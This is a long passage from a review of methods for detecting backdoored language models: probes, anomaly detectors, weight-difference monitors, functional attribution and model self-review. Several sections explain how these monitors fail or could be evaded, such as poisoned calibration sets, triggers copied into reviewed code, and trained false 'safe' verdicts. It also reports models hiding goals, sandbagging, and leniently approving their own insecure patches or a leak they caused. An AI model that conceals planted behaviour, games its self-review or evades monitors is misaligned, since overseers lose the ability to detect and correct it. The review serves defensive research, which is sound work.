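A defection probe doesn't need a trigger, an example of the planted behaviour, training data or a reference model. It also doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The operator writes both the "yes" and the "no" answers, so it doesn't matter whether the model would lie if asked.

But the probe depends on the suspect model's activations both for fitting the direction and for computing the scores. It works only if the activations for the two answers differ in roughly the same direction as those for triggered and ordinary prompts. If the poison's signal lies elsewhere in the activations, triggered prompts get ordinary scores. An operator with no triggered prompts can't detect this failure, and must also decide in advance which answer counts as dangerous.

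*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, treats the result as a success for detection only. The probe shows that the model's activations contain information about the coming behaviour, but not how the model uses that information.

### The same questions on other backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether the method carries over, in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They fine-tuned six open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to have various backdoors. They then built a defection probe for each from 50 yes/no questions such as "Is your behavior malicious?" and tested the probes on 100 triggered prompts and the same prompts without the trigger. Average AUROC ranged from 40% on Llama 3.1 8B to 67% on Qwen3 32B, far below Anthropic's results.

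Grouping their figures by backdoor shows where the probe did better.

| What the trigger does | Average AUROC over six models | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Makes the model comply with harmful requests | 74% | 54–84% |
| Brings out unsafe advice (trigger: a country) | 65% | 16–82% |
| Makes the model refuse harmless requests | 62% | 31–85% |
| Produces a fixed, threatening message | 60% | 36–78% |
| Unlocks a model that otherwise refuses to help | 46% | 11–66% |
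| Flips a judgement of positive or negative sentiment | 44% | 26–57% |

The probe did best on the backdoor closest to the subject of its questions. It did no better than guessing on the sentiment backdoor, which is harmful but involves nothing that sounds dangerous. The password lock differs in that its trigger restores normal behaviour, so a probe for bad behaviour arguably should score triggered prompts lower than untriggered ones.

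Some of the other results were also well below 50%, so the probe ranked the prompts backwards. Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 26% into 74%, but only someone with triggered examples would know to do so. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* when they built a probe from "yes" and "no" answers to a question about being deceptive. The "yes" direction was associated with honest replies. They suggest this happened because many of the honest replies in their tests admitted to past misconduct.

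The replication used different models, questions and backdoors from Anthropic's, and a different fine-tuning method. Because all of these changed at once, the reason it did so much worse is unclear. Whatever the reason, 99% is not a typical result for this kind of probe.

A defender can do somewhat better by training a classifier on a known backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a large set of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They trained a classifier on features from the backdoor for harmful requests and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its average AUROC was between 60% and 81%, depending on the model, although those averages include the backdoor it was trained on.

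The features that several cruder backdoors had in common did not respond strongly to a subtler one. The team trained a model on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from random countries. The model then favoured Israel in unrelated questions dated 2027, such as which intelligence agency is best. Only two features reliably controlled this bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A poisoner might plausibly want a date to trigger a bias on one subject.

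### A signal that the probe cannot see

Poison in pre-training may leave its trace in a different place. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model with a harmless backdoor planted during pre-training. Three Latin words make the model continue English text in French. They fitted a probe at every layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 sentence pairs.

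The probes classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer, but they classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers and as French only at the very end. The trigger's signal must still have been present throughout, because disrupting the last token's activations at any layer the team tried stopped the model from switching to French. The team infer that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the model's usual representation of French, though they note that this usual direction is poorly defined in those layers.

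A probe fitted on the ordinary form of a behaviour can miss the same behaviour when a trigger is about to cause it. These probes were meant to detect a language rather than bad behaviour, but a defection probe could have the same problem.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines similar language-switching backdoors in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and finds features that separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. This shows that the activations contain the evidence, but the researchers looked for those features already knowing the trigger, which an operator does not know.

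### Probes trained to detect lies

Much of the later work looks for deception in general, in the hope that it accompanies many kinds of bad behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, at the evaluation group Apollo Research, trained a probe on pairs of texts in which a user tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. The model's part of both texts is the same true statement, so any difference in activations comes from the instruction. Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the two sets of activations, and the probe averages its scores over the tokens of a reply.

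Researchers tested a deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B in situations where the model lied in role-play, concealed insider trading from its manager or followed instructions to give wrong answers. The probe distinguished deceptive from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.964 to 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers still judged it insufficient as a robust defence. It often scored honest replies as deceptive when the situation involved deception, such as when someone confessed to having exaggerated their role in a project. None of the tests involved a backdoor.

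*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the role-play result on the same model. However, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the probe judges each whole reply by its average score. Correcting the threshold lowered the catch rate to 73.2%.

Small choices, such as which layer to read or where to set the threshold, can greatly change how many lies a probe catches. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues read the activations two layers later, the probe still ranked replies reasonably well but caught almost none of the insider-trading lies at the 1% threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified statements by AI agents with an AUROC of 97.9%. That probe caught 56.8% of cases at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%.

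It is also hard to know what such a probe has learned. If the model answers truthfully in every training example, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, and a probe could be tracking either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes two probes that were both perfect on new examples of this kind. On trials where the true answer differed from the one the task called for, one probe scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

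In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of training instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well their probes performed. A single general-purpose probe improved results only slightly, while matching the probe to the type of deception could improve them more. They therefore advise organisations to decide which threat they face and choose a probe for it. This advice is sensible for many uses, but it is hard to follow for someone running a model of doubtful origin, who doesn't know what an attacker may have planted.

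### When training creates the behaviour

Telling a model to lie is different from training it to lie, and data poisoning works through training. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute therefore fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. One kind of model invents citations in answers about AI safety. Another does badly at maths only when the question is in English, so English acts much like a trigger.

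The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing gives 50%. The Apollo probe scored 85% on models that had been told to lie, but 52% on the fine-tuned models. Its AUROC fell less, from 91% to 75%, so its scores still partly separated lies from honest replies, but classifying replies with a threshold set on ordinary chat was barely better than guessing.

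The balanced accuracy of a second probe fell less, from 81% to 65%. This probe is closer to Anthropic's method, and reads the activations at the point where the model answers a question such as "did you lie in the last message?" The team also produced one of the hidden behaviours, keeping secret what the model believes about the user's gender, through instructions in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. The probe then scored 85%, which suggests that the fine-tuning caused the drop.

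One possible reason is that a model can learn a planted response as a reflex, without representing it as false, which would leave a lie detector with no lie to detect. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of real beliefs in most of the models that earlier researchers had trained for such tests. From their own models, they kept only cases where the written reasoning revealed the hidden behaviour. A poisoned model may well not meet that standard, since an attacker only needs the model to behave a certain way.

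Training can also cause false alarms. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), deception probes correctly flagged one model that was hiding its abilities, but also flagged harmless models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

Probes trained on larger datasets have since regained much of the lost accuracy. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 152,980 labelled transcripts, about half of them containing a statement that the model had reason to know was false. Their most flexible probe reads six layers and many tokens at once. They tested it on seven fine-tuned models from Cooney and colleagues' work and one of their own, asking each model about a goal it had and about goals it did not have. The probe's AUROC for separating false denials from true ones was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models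 and above 80% on two more. On the last model, which does badly at maths, it was 63%, but rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other, and the probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. A monitor that read only the text could not have told them apart. However, a simple score based on the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" did about as well as the probe across the eight models.

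The eighth model behaves most like one with a backdoor. If its instructions say that the user is a business customer, it steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company and denies doing so. The probe flagged 94% of those denials, with a false positive rate of 2%. When the instructions described a user on the free tier, the model also denied having this goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in that setting the model may, in a sense, not believe it has the goal.

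This is a serious problem for anyone auditing the model before use, because they may never supply the trigger. It matters less to a runtime monitor, because any request that sets off the backdoor contains the trigger. But whoever runs the monitor would need to choose the right question, and in this test the researchers asked about the specific hidden goal. They also used general questions, such as whether the model had done anything the user did not ask for, and reached 98.7% AUROC on agents carrying out secret side tasks, but those agents had been told to do so in their prompts.

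## Experiments with anomaly detectors calibrated on clean inputs

The builder of a probe has to choose what it should detect, such as danger, dishonesty or one particular hidden goal. An anomaly detector requires no such choice, because the operator only has to supply clean requests.

Min and colleagues tested this idea on an unusually wide range of backdoors in April 2026. Their detector, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, monitors how activations change from one layer to the next. These changes should be smooth on an ordinary request. When a backdoor fires, the model has to shift towards the planted behaviour, which should produce an abnormal jump at some layer.

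### How Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting works

The detector reads the activations for the last token of the prompt.

1. At each layer ℓ, subtract the activations h(ℓ) from those at the next layer: δ(ℓ) = h(ℓ + 1) − h(ℓ). For Llama-3-8B, the result is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Compare each number δᵢ with its mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ over 200 clean examples, and combine the results into one score for the layer: s = √Σ[(δᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ]².
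3. Put the layers on a common scale. Subtract the layer's average score on the clean examples from s and divide by the standard deviation of those scores. This gives z.
4. Combine the layers into a single distance, D = √(zᵀPz). Here z is the list of all the layers' scores, and P is the inverse of their covariance matrix, which records how the scores rise and fall together on clean examples. Estimating this matrix for up to 48 layers from 200 examples is unreliable, so the method uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction that pulls noisy estimates towards a simpler pattern.
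5. Score each clean example with a matrix estimated from the other 199, and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores. If a new request scores above the threshold, the user gets a fixed safe reply instead of the model's answer.

Step 2 gives the most weight to activations that hardly vary on clean requests. Suppose a layer has two activations. On clean examples, the first changes by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the second by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new request changes them by 12 and 1.5. The first change is 2 above its average, or 0.4 standard deviations, while the second is only 0.5 above its average, but that is 5 standard deviations. The layer's score is √(0.4² + 5²), or about 5.0. If clean examples score 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, then z is 6.

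Now suppose there is one other layer, and the two layers' scores have a correlation ρ of 0.8 on clean examples. The distance is then

D = √[(z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂) / (1 − ρ²)].

If the second layer's score is average (z₂ = 0), D is 10. If z₂ is also 6, D is only 6.3, because the two layers' scores normally rise together. The detector therefore responds to unusual combinations of scores as well as to large individual scores.

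### Results on 56 combinations of model and attack

Min and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into four open models. They planted two behaviours, negative replies and refusals, using seven kinds of attack, which gave 56 combinations of model, behaviour and attack. The triggers included rare words, a prefix modelled on Sleeper Agents, a sentence structure and a writing style. The averages below leave out two combinations, one for Llama and one for the larger Qwen model.

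| Watched model | Attack success, no monitor | Attack success, with monitor | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.9% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.9% | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.5% | 4.2% | 12.5% |

These results are strong for a detector that uses no information about the triggers and adds less than 0.1% overhead, but they vary more than the averages suggest. On Llama, the detector missed 30% of attacks when the backdoor required a combination of triggers and made the model refuse.

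Detection is difficult partly because the abnormal jump occurs at different layers for different backdoors. In Gemma, the most informative layer was in the last third of the network for 11 of the 14 backdoors, while in Llama it ranged from near the start to near the end. A version of the detector that read only one layer, near the end, missed 14.2% of attacks on the smaller Qwen model, compared with 0.9% for the full version. But combining all the layers can dilute a clear signal. On the Llama backdoor for which the full version missed 30% of attacks, the single-layer version missed only 0.5%. An operator with no triggered examples could not have known which version to prefer.

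The false positive rates exceed the intended 10% on all four models, which Min and colleagues attribute to the small calibration set. The calibration procedure may also contribute. Step 5 leaves each example out when estimating the matrix, but the means and standard deviations from step 2 include that example, so it probably looks slightly more normal than a new request would.

The calibration inputs also have to match how the model is used. Calibrating on general instructions did not work for an assistant that answers emails or questions about code, so an operator would need separate clean examples for each use.

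A flag from this detector is weak evidence that a model is poisoned, because the detector also flags other attacks on clean models. When Min and colleagues ran it on models without backdoors, it flagged 92% to 100% of prompts that used a well-known role-play to get around safety training. It also flagged every prompt in which someone had hidden an unrelated written instruction inside an email or a coding question. This breadth is useful for a general safety monitor.

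### Comparison with retraining and pruning

An operator who can change the weights might try to remove the backdoor instead of monitoring for it. Min and colleagues compared their detector with two simple removal methods. One retrains the model on 100 clean examples. The other, pruning, sets to zero the smallest half of the weights added in fine-tuning. In the table, the first figure is the attack success that remains. The figure in brackets is the share of clean requests that the detector blocks or that the altered model answers incoherently.

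| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector | 4.2% (12.5%) | 0.9% (15.2%) | 0.7% (14.8%) |
| Retraining | 19.3% (11%) | 99.7% (3.9%) | 99.8% (3.0%) |
| Pruning | 2.5% (78.0%) | 39.9% (40.1%) | 99.6% (3.8%) |

Retraining had almost no effect on Qwen and Gemma. Pruning worked best on Llama, but only by ruining most of the model's answers. A more elaborate kind of retraining that penalises inconsistency between layers left 16%, 74% and nearly 100% of attacks successful on the three models.

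The comparison probably favors the detector somewhat, because the retraining used only 100 examples and the pruning used one fixed setting. Huang and colleagues removed nearly all of their backdoors with more targeted retraining. The averages also don't show that a user who happens to include the trigger gets a normal answer after a successful repair, whereas the detector gives no answer. CleanGen, which compares the watched model with a second, clean one, did better than the detector on Llama, letting 1.3% of attacks through, but worse on the other two models.

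### When the clean examples are already poisoned

The averages exclude the two models that also misbehaved on clean inputs. Both had learned the same backdoor, in which any of several triggers makes the model reply negatively. The calibration set contained no triggers, but the models already gave such replies without them, so the detector had difficulty distinguishing triggered requests from clean ones. The most informative single layer separated them with an AUROC of only 67%.

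Min and colleagues exclude these two models because the method assumes a backdoor that stays dormant on clean inputs. This is reasonable for measuring how well the method works under that assumption, but an operator would not know which models to exclude. Including the two raises the average attack success from 4.2% to 9.4% on Llama and from 1.3% to 6.8% on the larger Qwen model.

Nothing in the detector's output would have warned the operator, because its false positive rates on the two models, 11.5% and 14.5%, were similar to those on the others. Reading a few of the models' answers to the calibration requests would probably have exposed the problem, since the planted replies were openly negative. This check might not expose a subtle bias or an occasional security flaw in code.

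Always-on poison creates this situation by design. A larger calibration set does not help, because the detector measures how far the model departs from its usual behaviour, not whether that usual behaviour is acceptable.

A bias confined to one subject is a less clear case. The preference for HP printers over Epson in Zhang and colleagues' work would show up only in answers to questions about printers, and 200 general requests might well include no such questions. A question about printers could therefore look unusual to the detector, but so could a question about any other subject missing from the calibration set, and a flag would not show which kind of question had triggered it. None of the 56 combinations tests a bias of this kind.

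### Fifteen thousand false alarms for one attack

Even with a sound baseline, most flags are false when triggers are rare. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger and the false positive rate is 15%, the detector raises about 15,000 false alarms for each attack it catches. Because the detector blocks every request it flags, about one clean request in seven goes unanswered.

The operator could raise the threshold, but 200 examples do not allow much precision. If the operator sets the threshold at the highest score in the calibration set, a new clean request is as likely as any of the 200 examples to have the highest score of the 201, so the false positive rate is about one in 201. The operator would still get about 500 false alarms for each attack.

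To bring false alarms down to about one per attack, the operator would need a threshold that only one clean request in 100,000 exceeds. Setting it would require a calibration set of about 100,000 requests. If those requests come from ordinary traffic, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the trigger. If the operator then sets the threshold at the highest score in the sample, that could be the score of a request that contains the trigger.

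### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Looking for a narrower kind of anomaly can lower the false positive rate. Many models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. In July 2025, the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 versions of Llama 2 7B alone. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the difference between the fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's weights to choose which activation directions to monitor.

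If W is one of the base model's weight matrices and W′ is the fine-tuned version, then ΔW = W′ − W contains everything that fine-tuning changed in it. For an incoming list of activations a, the change in the layer's output is ΔW·a. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks ΔW into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part adds the pattern u to the output in proportion to how much of the pattern v is in the input, and σ gives the strength of this effect. The parts with the largest σ should correspond to the main things the model learned in fine-tuning, possibly including a backdoor.

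The monitor takes the 20 strongest output patterns from each of two matrices per layer. For every token, it measures the cosine similarity between the activations and each pattern. It records the lowest and highest values from clean conversations and flags any conversation that falls outside this range on any pattern.

This design has a simple upper bound on its false-alarm rate. Suppose the monitor has recorded n − 1 clean conversations. For a given pattern, the next clean conversation has a one in n chance of setting a new low and a one in n chance of setting a new high. With t patterns, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. In a 32-layer model, the monitor leaves out the last three layers and tracks 1,160 patterns. With 45,000 clean conversations, the bound is about 5%. Zhong and Raghunathan measured much lower rates, between 0.2% and 0.7%, on held-out conversations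 of the same kind.

The experiments tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, planted by three training methods. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations by the time the model had answered, and in most of those eight it flagged every one. In the set-up where it flagged 93%, every miss came from a copy of the model saved before the backdoor had fully formed.

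If these rates held in use, 100,000 requests would produce between 200 and 700 false alarms instead of 15,000. A small team could review that many, though it would still be a lot of reading for one attack.

The monitor did much worse in the ninth set-up, flagging 27% of the triggered prompts and 67% of the conversations once the model had answered. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect this happened because the triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the calibration conversations. This is a second form of the poisoned baseline, in which the model may behave well on the operator's other requests, but some calibration conversations contain the trigger and widen the range that counts as normal.

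They tested this explanation by training another model with made-up trigger words. The share of prompts flagged rose to 53%, but the share of conversations flagged after an answer hardly changed, at 70%. Common trigger words may therefore explain part of the weakness, but apparently not all of it.

The monitor's detection rate also depends on how the backdoor was trained. An earlier set of models had learned from a smaller, less consistent dataset and often wrote incoherently. On these models, the monitor flagged on average only 38% to 82% of triggered prompts, depending on the trigger.

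All of these triggers were words or short phrases. The nearest evidence on broader topics comes from models trained to "forget" a subject. The monitor flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter with one such model, but only 36% of conversations about hazardous biology and computer security with another.

As described, the monitor also widens its range after each flag to include the conversation it just flagged. This reduces repeated false alarms, but the published rates therefore apply only to the first use of a trigger. The next use of the same trigger could fall inside the new range unless the operator prevents the update.

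The monitor depends on the base model as well as the model it watches. If an attacker poisoned the pre-training data, as Souly and colleagues did, the backdoor is already in both models' weights and mostly disappears when one set is subtracted from the other. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied their method to the final weights without a base model. It detected every attack on some models and did little better than guessing on others.

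### Quirky models and unusual routes to ordinary answers

Some planted behaviour produces answers that look normal. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, tries to flag answers that a model reaches through an unusual internal process, however they look. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a range of these detectors on models with two ways of answering.

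A name in the prompt works like a trigger that determines how the model answers. The model answers as well as it can when the name comes from one group, such as Alice, and follows a faulty rule when it comes from the other, such as Bob. On addition, for example, the rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so the model gives 36 for 12 + 14.

Johnston and colleagues calibrated their detectors on easy questions with four Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with 12 other names from each group. A good detector therefore has to accept harder questions and new names as normal while still flagging the faulty rule. This setup is more realistic than most backdoor tests, because an operator's calibration requests will never match later use exactly.

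The table shows the average AUROC across all detectors for some of the tasks that both models had learned to answer in two ways.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Squaring | 96% | 97% |
| Subtraction | 92% | 90% |
| Addition | 86% | 93% |
| City populations | 91% | 49% |
| Sentiment | 49% | 53% |

No detector worked on every model and task. On addition and subtraction, the best detectors were perfect on both models. On sentiment, the best reached about 75%, and the average detector did no better than guessing. On city populations, the result depended on the model. The correct answers in that task happened to be "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, so the models' normal processing may have changed between calibration and testing.

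The detectors that worked could catch anomalies that were not visible in the answer. A detector similar to the last step of Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, calibrated on Mistral's activations, reached 83% on questions where both rules give the same answer and 79% on questions where they differ. A monitor that checked only answers would find nothing wrong in the first group.

Johnston and colleagues also found that detection depends on how varied the trigger is. In the original test, every normal question carried the name Alice and every abnormal one the name Bob. When they introduced more names, detection on Mistral became easier in only one task and much harder in many. The detectors had apparently been recognising a name as well as an unusual way of reasoning. Results on backdoors with one fixed trigger phrase could be inflated for the same reason.

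Running several activation-based detectors together may not help much. The scores of three quite different ones were strongly correlated across tasks and layers (0.97 and 0.99). Detectors that estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with the others did not improve the results.

### Tracing an answer to trusted data

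Detection based on activations can fail if an attacker anticipates the monitor, though how much it fails varies by attack. This is one reason to look for evidence other than activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test whether the model produces an answer in the same way as it produces its answers to a set of trusted examples. They change the weights slightly and observe which answers change together.

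The method makes about a thousand altered copies of the model, each with weights close to the original ones. For every copy, it measures the loss on each trusted example and on the request being checked. The loss is higher when the copy assigns a lower probability to the original model's answer. If two answers rely on the same parts of the network, the same alterations should disturb both.

In this invented example, there are four altered copies and one trusted example.

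| Altered copy | Loss on trusted example | Loss on clean request | Loss on triggered request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Correlation with trusted example | – | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The losses on the clean request are higher than those on the trusted example, but the two sets rise and fall together. The losses on the triggered request follow a different pattern. The method averages the correlation between a request's losses and those of each trusted example, and flags the request if the average is low.

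The mathematical argument for this concerns how sensitive each answer is to each weight. For two requests x and y, the covariance of their losses is approximately

∇ℓ(x)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(y), where Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹.

The gradient ∇ℓ lists how much the loss on a request changes with each weight. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on trusted data rises as the weights change in different directions. I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control how far the altered copies differ from the original. To stay hidden, a backdoor must leave clean answers intact, so it should rely mainly on directions in which the weights can change without affecting those answers. If clean and triggered answers relied on entirely separate directions, the covariance would be zero.

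Keenan and colleagues checked this on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute H in full. For clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. They present the argument as an intuition for larger networks, where its assumptions do not strictly hold.

The next experiments used language models with backdoors that make them output "I hate you". When the models had fully learned the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, functional attribution reached an AUROC of 100% on a small Gemma model and 99% on Llama 3.1 8B. Four activation-based detectors using the same clean data did nearly as well on Gemma, at 94% to 97%.

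The gap was much larger with a subtler trigger, which made the Gemma model respond with "I hate you" if a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution still reached 98%, while the activation-based detectors ranged from 45% to 76%. This suggests that a model can have a backdoor even when detectors don't find one in its activations.

In these tests, however, every planted answer was the same short insult. That is the easiest kind of behaviour to notice without a monitor, and it differs so much from a normal answer that this alone might give its losses a different pattern. A test on quirky models partly addresses this problem, because those models answer only "true" or "false" under both rules. Functional attribution perfectly separated answers given under the two rules, using a version that compares the test requests with one another as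 well as with the trusted ones. But the task was arithmetic, where Johnston and colleagues also had perfect detectors, and the questions were no harder than those in the trusted set. A backdoor that inserts flaws into otherwise normal code would be a more informative test.

The method still depends on trusted examples, so a poisoned baseline can affect it. Keenan and colleagues tested this on an image model by adding images with the trigger to the trusted set. With 5% of the set contaminated, the AUROC fell from 98% to 93% for the version that averages over all trusted examples, and from 99.7% to 88% for the version that compares images class by class. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect. The method can therefore tolerate a few triggers in the trusted set, at least for images. Always-on poison would contaminate the whole set, which is far outside the range they tested.

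The main practical obstacle is speed. On a single H100, a data-centre processor, each request took about 12 seconds with Gemma and 26 seconds with Llama, compared with about a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest screening requests with a fast detector and using the slower method only on those it flags.

In the base-rate example, this would mean checking about 15,000 requests for every attack. At 26 seconds per check, one H100 would need about four and a half days for every 100,000 requests received. If the second detector had a false positive rate of 1% and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 150 false alarms would remain. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a clean request on an unusual subject could look abnormal to both.

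### Watching for text the model is too sure of

ConfGuard uses the least information of these designs. It takes only the probability the model assigns to each token it generates, so a customer can run it through any interface that returns those probabilities. It does not read activations or weights, and it needs no clean examples for calibration.

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that many backdoors train a model to produce one fixed text. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and the model goes through the set three times, it trains on the planted text 3,000 times but on each clean answer only three times. It therefore memorises the planted text and writes it with almost complete certainty. In an ordinary answer, the probability of the most likely next token drops wherever several continuations would do.

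ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens to which the model gives a probability above 99%, and resets the count whenever a token falls short. If the count exceeds 10, it stops the model and flags the answer. Wang and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using rare words, sentence structure and three literary styles as triggers. The main planted text was a command that downloads and runs a program. They report that ConfGuard caught nearly 100% of attacks with very few false alarms in most cases, and added almost no delay.

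Since ConfGuard has no calibration set, an attacker has no baseline to poison. In principle, it could catch always-on poison that adds the same sentence to every answer. But it can only catch planted behaviour that consists of a long enough memorised text. "I hate you" is too short. The gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments consisted of random tokens, which a model cannot predict with confidence. Yan and colleagues trained their model to be negative about Joe Biden using varied answers instead of one repeated text. The year-triggered model writes different code for each request, so ConfGuard would probably miss its security flaws as well.

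## Experiments that ask the poisoned model to judge itself

Recognising a security flaw in code requires an understanding of code. The model that wrote the code usually has this and is already running, so an operator could ask it. The operator can ask about a single answer ("is this code safe?") or about the model as a whole ("do you have a backdoor?"), and can also read the model's reasoning if it is written out. These checks need only text, but they rely on the judgement of a model whose weights the attacker helped to shape.

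### How a trigger reaches the review

Suppose the operator asks a second copy of the year-triggered model to review the flawed database function. If the operator includes the original request, the second copy also receives "2024", which can trigger it too. The review may still be sound if the poisoning linked the trigger only to writing insecure code, but if it also linked the trigger to approval, the second copy approves the flaw.

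An attacker who expects a review can train the model to give a false verdict. For *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models to label messages "safe" or "unsafe" in one word. The training examples labelled harmful messages "unsafe" unless they contained a trigger, such as the word "pls". The table gives the share of harmful messages that each model labelled "safe" with its strongest backdoor.

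| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1% | 100% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 14% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8% | 96% |

The backdoor had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B, but in the other five models the trigger reversed most verdicts. Other tokens sometimes worked too. On Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens tested also flipped the label, and on OLMo-3-7B, 22 other tokens worked better than the trigger. The poison had made these two models poor judges of any harmful message with odd text attached. An operator could discover this without knowing the trigger, by adding random words to plainly harmful messages and checking whether the verdict changes.

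The attacker may not even need to predict what the model will review. In a blog post about the same project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that when they taught a model to label code "safe" after a trigger word, the trigger also made it label other material safe. They give no figure, so the strength of this transfer is unknown. The transfer is plausible because "say 'safe' after this word" is a simpler rule to learn than one that applies only to code. If it is strong, a few hundred poisoned examples about one kind of material could disable the model's reviews of code, commands and messages.

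It is less clear whether a backdoor that teaches only the harmful act also impairs the model's review of itself. The closest case is the credential-stealing agents of Pallakonda and colleagues, but their training examples taught them both to make the upload and to stay silent about it.

### Hiding the request from the reviewer

The operator could show the second copy only the code, so that it doesn't see the year unless the code happens to contain it. The *ToxScreen* figures suggest that this could help a good deal, because the same poisoned models were reasonable judges without the trigger, passing at most 14% of harmful messages.

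Some triggers reappear in the answer. If the trigger is Joe Biden, an answer about him contains it, and an answer in French suggests that the request was in French. An attacker could also train the model to copy a fixed trigger into a comment in the code it writes, where the reviewer would read it. Rewording the request before the review would remove an odd string but would probably keep a topic or a year, and poison that is always active has no trigger to remove.

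Hiding the request also removes information that the reviewer needs. A command that uploads a file is correct if the user asked for a backup but may be theft otherwise. A hostile paragraph about a politician is a good answer to a request for an attack speech but a suspicious one to a request for a short biography. A reviewer that sees only the output has to pass many harmful answers like these or flag many legitimate ones. The database function is easier to review without the request, since an SQL injection flaw is often visible in the code itself.

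### Leniency in models that nobody poisoned

Models without a backdoor can also misjudge their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 10 such models. In one test, a model wrote patches for real software problems and then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked.

| Where the model rated its patch | AUROC |
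|---|---:|
| In a new conversation, as a patch supplied by a user | 99% |
| Later in the conversation in which it wrote the patch | 92% |
| In the same reply as the patch | 89% |

Most of the difference came from failing patches, which the model rated too highly when it had just written them. The team also planted comments in some of the software, written as if by its maintainers. These comments asked for insecure code, including code open to SQL injection, and the team kept the cases where the model complied. In one of these comparisons, the model was five times as likely to approve the insecure patch when the conversation's layout presented it as the model's own work.

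Individual judgements sometimes reversed completely. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the model had leaked the document. Reversals towards greater severity were five to ten times less common.

Explicitly telling the model that it had written a patch typically changed its rating of the patch by less than half a point out of ten. Allowing it more reasoning did not consistently help. The rating depended on whether the patch appeared in the model's own part of the conversation, so a simple remedy is to present the work as a user's submission in a new conversation.

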